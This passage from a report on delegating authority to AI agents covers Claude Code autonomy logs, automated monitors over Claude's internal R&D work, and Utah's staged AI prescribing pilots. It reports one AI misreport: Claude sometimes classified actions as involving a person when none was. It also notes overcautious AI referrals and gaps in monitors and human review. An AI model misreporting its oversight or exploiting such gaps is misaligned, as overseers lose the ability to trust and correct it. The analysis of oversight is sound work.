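The company could also follow Tomašev and colleagues and set authority payment by payment. The agent might have standing permission to pay a regular supplier small amounts, but need approval whenever a supplier's bank details changed. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible action, which would include an immediate transfer of any size. The queue would help here too, because a clerk could still stop the payment.

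### How much freedom users give a coding agent

None of these scales predicts how much authority people will give agents, but the companies that sell agents have records of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks the user to approve each action by default but lets them switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%.

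Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of turns.

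The study also compared different people. It covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily probably trusted it more to begin with, and those who disliked it may have stopped long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. The logs therefore show that heavy users supervise differently, but not how much a typical person changes with experience.

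Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It classified 73% as having a person involved in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if an agent takes 100 actions to finish a task and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because such actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

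People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so users seem to stop doing so on the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to see. However, complex tasks are not necessarily risky, and most of the actions were low-risk.

Users who do keep the approval step may not gain much from it. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. We can't tell from this rate alone whether users are careless. If 5% of requests were harmful, a careful user could refuse all of them, plus a few harmless ones, and still approve 93%. Someone who refused 7% at random would have the same approval rate but stop only about 7% of the harmful requests. To tell these two users apart, the logs would have to identify which requests were harmful.

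The programmer Simon Willison thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe, and prefers Claude Code's "auto mode", which blocks some actions itself. But he noted that auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases in one set of results.

### What the seller cannot see

Logs are good evidence about behaviour that people might misreport in a survey. Few users could say accurately how often they interrupt an agent, but the company selling it can count interruptions across millions of sessions. The company can also see trends quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

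But the logs usually don't record what happened after an agent acted. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that its agents ordered went through, or whether a customer's staff later reviewed an agent's work. It also could not link the separate actions of other companies' agents into whole jobs. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking its classifications against the underlying data. When staff could check, they found that Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when no one was, so the 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. The logs also cover only Anthropic's customers, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test output by running it before they use it. That kind of test isn't available for work such as checking whether an invoice is genuine.

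Anthropic nevertheless advises policy makers against requiring people to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The laboratory evidence on complacency gives this some support. But the study did not compare how many mistakes users caught under each method or how much harm followed, and the company earns money when people use its agents more.

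The mix of use also depends on the product. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that people were learning, refining work or getting feedback in just over half of conversations with its chatbot, while businesses that connected their own software to its models mostly automated tasks. Either record alone would give a misleading picture of how people delegate.

### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which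 runs from no AI to full autonomy. An AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the work was fully autonomous. The share of tasks above a threshold can rise very quickly, because a modest change in each task may push many of them over it. The estimate is still strong evidence of a large shift at this company, although Claude is rating its own role. It gives little information about which functions people handed over, because a task counts as led by Claude whether Claude chose the experiment or only ran one that a person had designed.

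The same report describes how the agents were supervised. One monitor screened their actions before they happened and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August. Another checked finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to human reviewers. Engineers also watched their own agents, but at this scale most of the company's central checking was automated.

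### Workers who did not choose the level

In these records, the person who delegates is usually the person using the agent. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management whose employers had made the decision to delegate. From these interviews, which lasted about an hour and a half each, they identified three roles that AI systems had taken.

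For doctors, the software served as an assistant that flagged something on a scan, and the doctor made the decision and answered for it. For bank staff, it served as an arbiter that approved or refused loans, while they explained the result to the customer. For shop workers and managers, it was closer to a manager, because it set schedules or made recommendations that everybody expected them to follow.

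Lee and colleagues call the bank's arrangement an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers answer for decisions that the AI has made. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and most of the systems were of older kinds than the agents in Anthropic's logs. But the interviews reveal a problem that a log of clicks would not show and that the scale by Feng and colleagues does not capture. A loan officer who cannot change a refusal is not an approver, and is not quite an observer either, since an observer can at least switch the system off.

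Workers' needs also depend on their role. A doctor needs a way to check the software's finding, and a loan officer needs reasons and alternatives to offer the customer. People whose work an AI directs need a way to challenge its decisions over time. If the company's invoice agent refused payments by itself, the clerk who took the suppliers' calls would need the reason for each refusal and a way to reopen the case, even if her employer no longer considered her part of the decision.

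## Utah's AI prescribing pilots, stage by stage

In Utah, some prescriptions go out under a doctor's name after an AI system has done most of the work. In two pilots there, doctors check less as the AI handles more patients. The state has published much of the paperwork, so outsiders can see which functions it let the companies hand over to AI, at what level of automation, and on what evidence.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a profession's regulator to waive state rules for one company, initially for up to 12 months. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

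### Renewing old prescriptions and writing new ones

The first pilot went live in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. Software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The AI then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor. The pilot originally covered about 190 drugs, from vitamin D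 to blood thinners.

The second pilot began in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne. Patients pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the limits. The AI may choose only mild topical drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules called hard stops make it turn away or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drugs.

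| Function | Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Information acquisition | High. The AI reads the label, fetches records and questions the patient | High. The AI collects the patient's details |
| Diagnosis | Information analysis | High. A doctor diagnosed the illness, and the AI judges whether the drug still suits the patient | High. The AI identifies acne and grades it |
| Choice of drug | Decision selection | A doctor chose the drug. The AI decides whether to continue it, at level 5, then 7, then about 8 | The AI chooses from a short list, at level 5, then 7, then about 8 |
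| Issuing the prescription | Action implementation | Automatic after approval, later without it | Automatic after approval, later without it |

In decision-making, the AI is at level 5 on the ten-level scale while a doctor has to approve each prescription. It moves to level 7 once doctors review its decisions only afterwards, and to about level 8 when they check only a sample, because nobody looks at most of its decisions.

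| Phase | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla, as Bruce reported | Nolla, in the state's FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription, until they agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no hard stops over hundreds of cases |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly reviews |
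| Sampling | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample | At least 10% a month |

The two accounts of Nolla's phases may differ because the FAQ describes rules for a group of pilots. A fixed count lets the AI advance after 100 patients even if doctors often disagreed with it, while under the FAQ's version advancing depends on its performance. Accounts of Doctronic's phases differ too. Under the agreement, doctors check all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in that phase.

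In both pilots, only the decision's level of automation changes. Intake and diagnosis are highly automated from the start. The approval phase therefore tests whether doctors agree with the AI's conclusions, but doctors never gather the information themselves for comparison.

### What the four-stage model would allow

Under the model, decisions can be highly automated when the risk is low, and the wrong acne cream usually does little harm. Nolla's planned move to levels 7 and 8 is therefore within the model's upper bound, provided the diagnosis is reliable. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless, but the patient goes without the right treatment.

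That harm is mostly reversible, but only if somebody notices it. Acne treatments take weeks to work, so a misdiagnosed patient gets no early sign of the error and may conclude that the cream is weak. She also has nothing to compare her prescription with. A follow-up with a doctor after two or three months would make the low risk rating more believable.

No single level of automation suits every drug on Doctronic's list. Mistakenly renewing vitamin D is trivial, but mistakenly renewing the blood thinner apixaban can cause serious bleeding, and failing to renew it can lead to a stroke. For a decision like renewing apixaban, under the model, the AI would suggest one option and a doctor would choose. Level 5 is one step above this limit, and levels 7 and 8 are three and four steps above it.

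The state has since moved towards separate limits for different drugs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before every renewal and a doctor to see the patient at about 90 days. Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital have now come off the list. Each group of medicines must also reach its own total of 250 prescriptions, and the office must agree, before the group can leave the approval phase.

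The memo is less convincing about patients' records. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health record but not require it, partly because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo proposed blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. The office also relied on doctors reviewing every renewal, but those reviews stop when the approval phase ends, and missing records matter more from then on.

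The office also had better arguments. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement would shut many of them out. Ordinary renewals are often cursory, done by a covering doctor working through a queue, so a fair comparison is with the care patients get now. But the office conceded that missing information does the most harm in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

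### What 100 or 250 patients can establish

By the 3/*n* rule, if no errors were found at Nolla's thresholds of 100 and 500 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% and 0.6%, respectively, which is reasonable assurance for acne creams. For blood thinners, the rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 renewals without an error, which would be alarming if the errors were serious.

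If doctors disagree with five of an AI's first 100 prescriptions, the AI meets a 95% agreement standard, but the long-run rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%.

A rule that the AI must miss no hard stops gives less assurance than it seems to, because most patients don't trigger one. If 5% of applicants should be stopped, 300 cases would include about 15 such patients, and catching all 15 would only rule out a miss rate above 18%, at 95% confidence. Testers could estimate the miss rate far more precisely by giving the AI several hundred invented patients who should all be turned away.

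Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients was weaker still, averaging little more than one patient per drug across 190 drugs. Counting by group helps, but one common drug can fill a group's quota. The list classes flecainide with ordinary blood pressure pills, so if the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals of blood pressure pills could have moved flecainide into the next phase without a doctor having checked a single flecainide renewal.

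The published results cover Doctronic's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information on the other six. They thought about 19 of the 28 referrals were appropriate and nine were overcautious.

Agreement on renewals was 91%, which would fall short of the 95% in the FAQ's account of Nolla's pilot. Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor thought so. The second doctors looked at renewals the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent evaluation, and its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with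 each other.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure in later phases.

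### What a doctor reading the AI's record would miss

The doctors judged whether each renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement is evidence about the AI's decisions, but very little evidence about how well it gathered that information. As with the prosecutor's investigation, a doctor could reason carefully from a selected record and still reach the wrong conclusion.

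The office's memo lists information that might be missing. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient received, but may lack her latest kidney tests, her blood pressure readings, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder that she doesn't mention when renewing an antidepressant. Suppose a hospital told a patient to stop a blood pressure drug last week because she kept fainting. The old prescription may still look active. If the AI doesn't ask about hospital visits, or she forgets to mention this one, it recommends renewal, a doctor who reads its summary agrees, and the pilot counts the mistake as a success.

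A doctor who saw only the AI's acne grade could not tell if the rash was something else. Photographs would help her check the diagnosis, but they would show only the skin the patient photographed. Having two doctors approve each prescription protects against one being careless, but both would miss whatever the record left out. A pharmacist might notice a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, but is poorly placed to question the diagnosis.

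Under the state's plan, outside auditors will read logs of the AI's decisions, but those logs have the same gaps. The auditors will also stress-test its safeguards, which is more promising because testers know the truth about the cases they invent. The most direct check would be for doctors to question a random sample of real patients without seeing the AI's notes, then compare the two histories. For Doctronic, they could also compare its renewals with the full records of patients who agree to share them.

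### Who answers for a mistake, and what stops a pilot

Each prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, patients can still sue, and the companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. In the first pilot, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked Doctronic to remove the disclaimer and not to apply the cap to renewals. The state learned from this, and the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming any liability for medical harm.

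The named doctor's position is less clear. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who had no contact with the patient and was involved in a renewal only as its named prescriber. She could still be sued, but she has one less reason to look at renewals that no longer need her approval.

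The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and both companies report to it monthly. Nolla must also report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to approving every prescription. In these pilots, the machine can lose authority as well as gain it, depending on its record, whereas adaptive systems respond to a person's workload. The weakness is that a company can report an injury only if it learns of it. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who bleeds after a bad renewal will go to a hospital, where staff may not know that an AI was involved.

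### Doctors' objections and the replies

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned of only after it started. They argued that renewing a prescription calls for "reassessment and clinical decision-making" (quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work.

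Officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a fair reason not to stop the approval phase, but it doesn't address concerns about the later phases. Officials also invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals, and the board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office. Doctronic replied that it was taking part "in the process as designed", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*.

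The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, made the more detailed case in June, arguing that agreement rates alone cannot show that the AI is safe to work independently and that evaluators should also look for significant problems it misses. It warned of automation bias among the reviewing doctors and opposed any move to renewals without prior approval until independent evidence showed this was safe. The laboratory findings support its warning about bias, and the gaps in the AI's record support its argument about agreement rates.

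Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, warned that companies may be able to change an AI substantially after its approval with less scrutiny than it first had, TechTarget reports. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals had been overcautious. The state has said it is in no hurry for that change. If Doctronic made it, the agreement rates from the first five months would be out of date.

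### From acne to another condition

Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Zach Boyd, who directs the office, has named pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of routine diagnoses that AI might take on. A year of good results with acne would show that Nolla can verify patients, enforce its hard stops, send prescriptions to pharmacies and report problems on time. Much of this would carry over to a new condition.

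The diagnosis would not carry over from acne to urinary infections. Acne is visible and seldom urgent. To treat a urinary infection safely, an AI has to tell it from a kidney infection, which can become dangerous within days, and may need a urine test that an interview can't replace. The usual treatment is an oral antibiotic, which affects the whole body. Because intake, diagnosis and choice of drug would all differ, and a mistake would do more harm, sooner, doctors would need to start again by approving every prescription.

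Nolla's agreement gives some protection here, because the company may not use its waiver outside the approved proposal, and every party has to sign any amendment. But Utah does not always wait for one pilot's results before starting a harder one. Doctronic was still in its approval phase in mid-2026, a few months before the state let Nolla's AI write new prescriptions, and officials had about 40 more proposals to consider.
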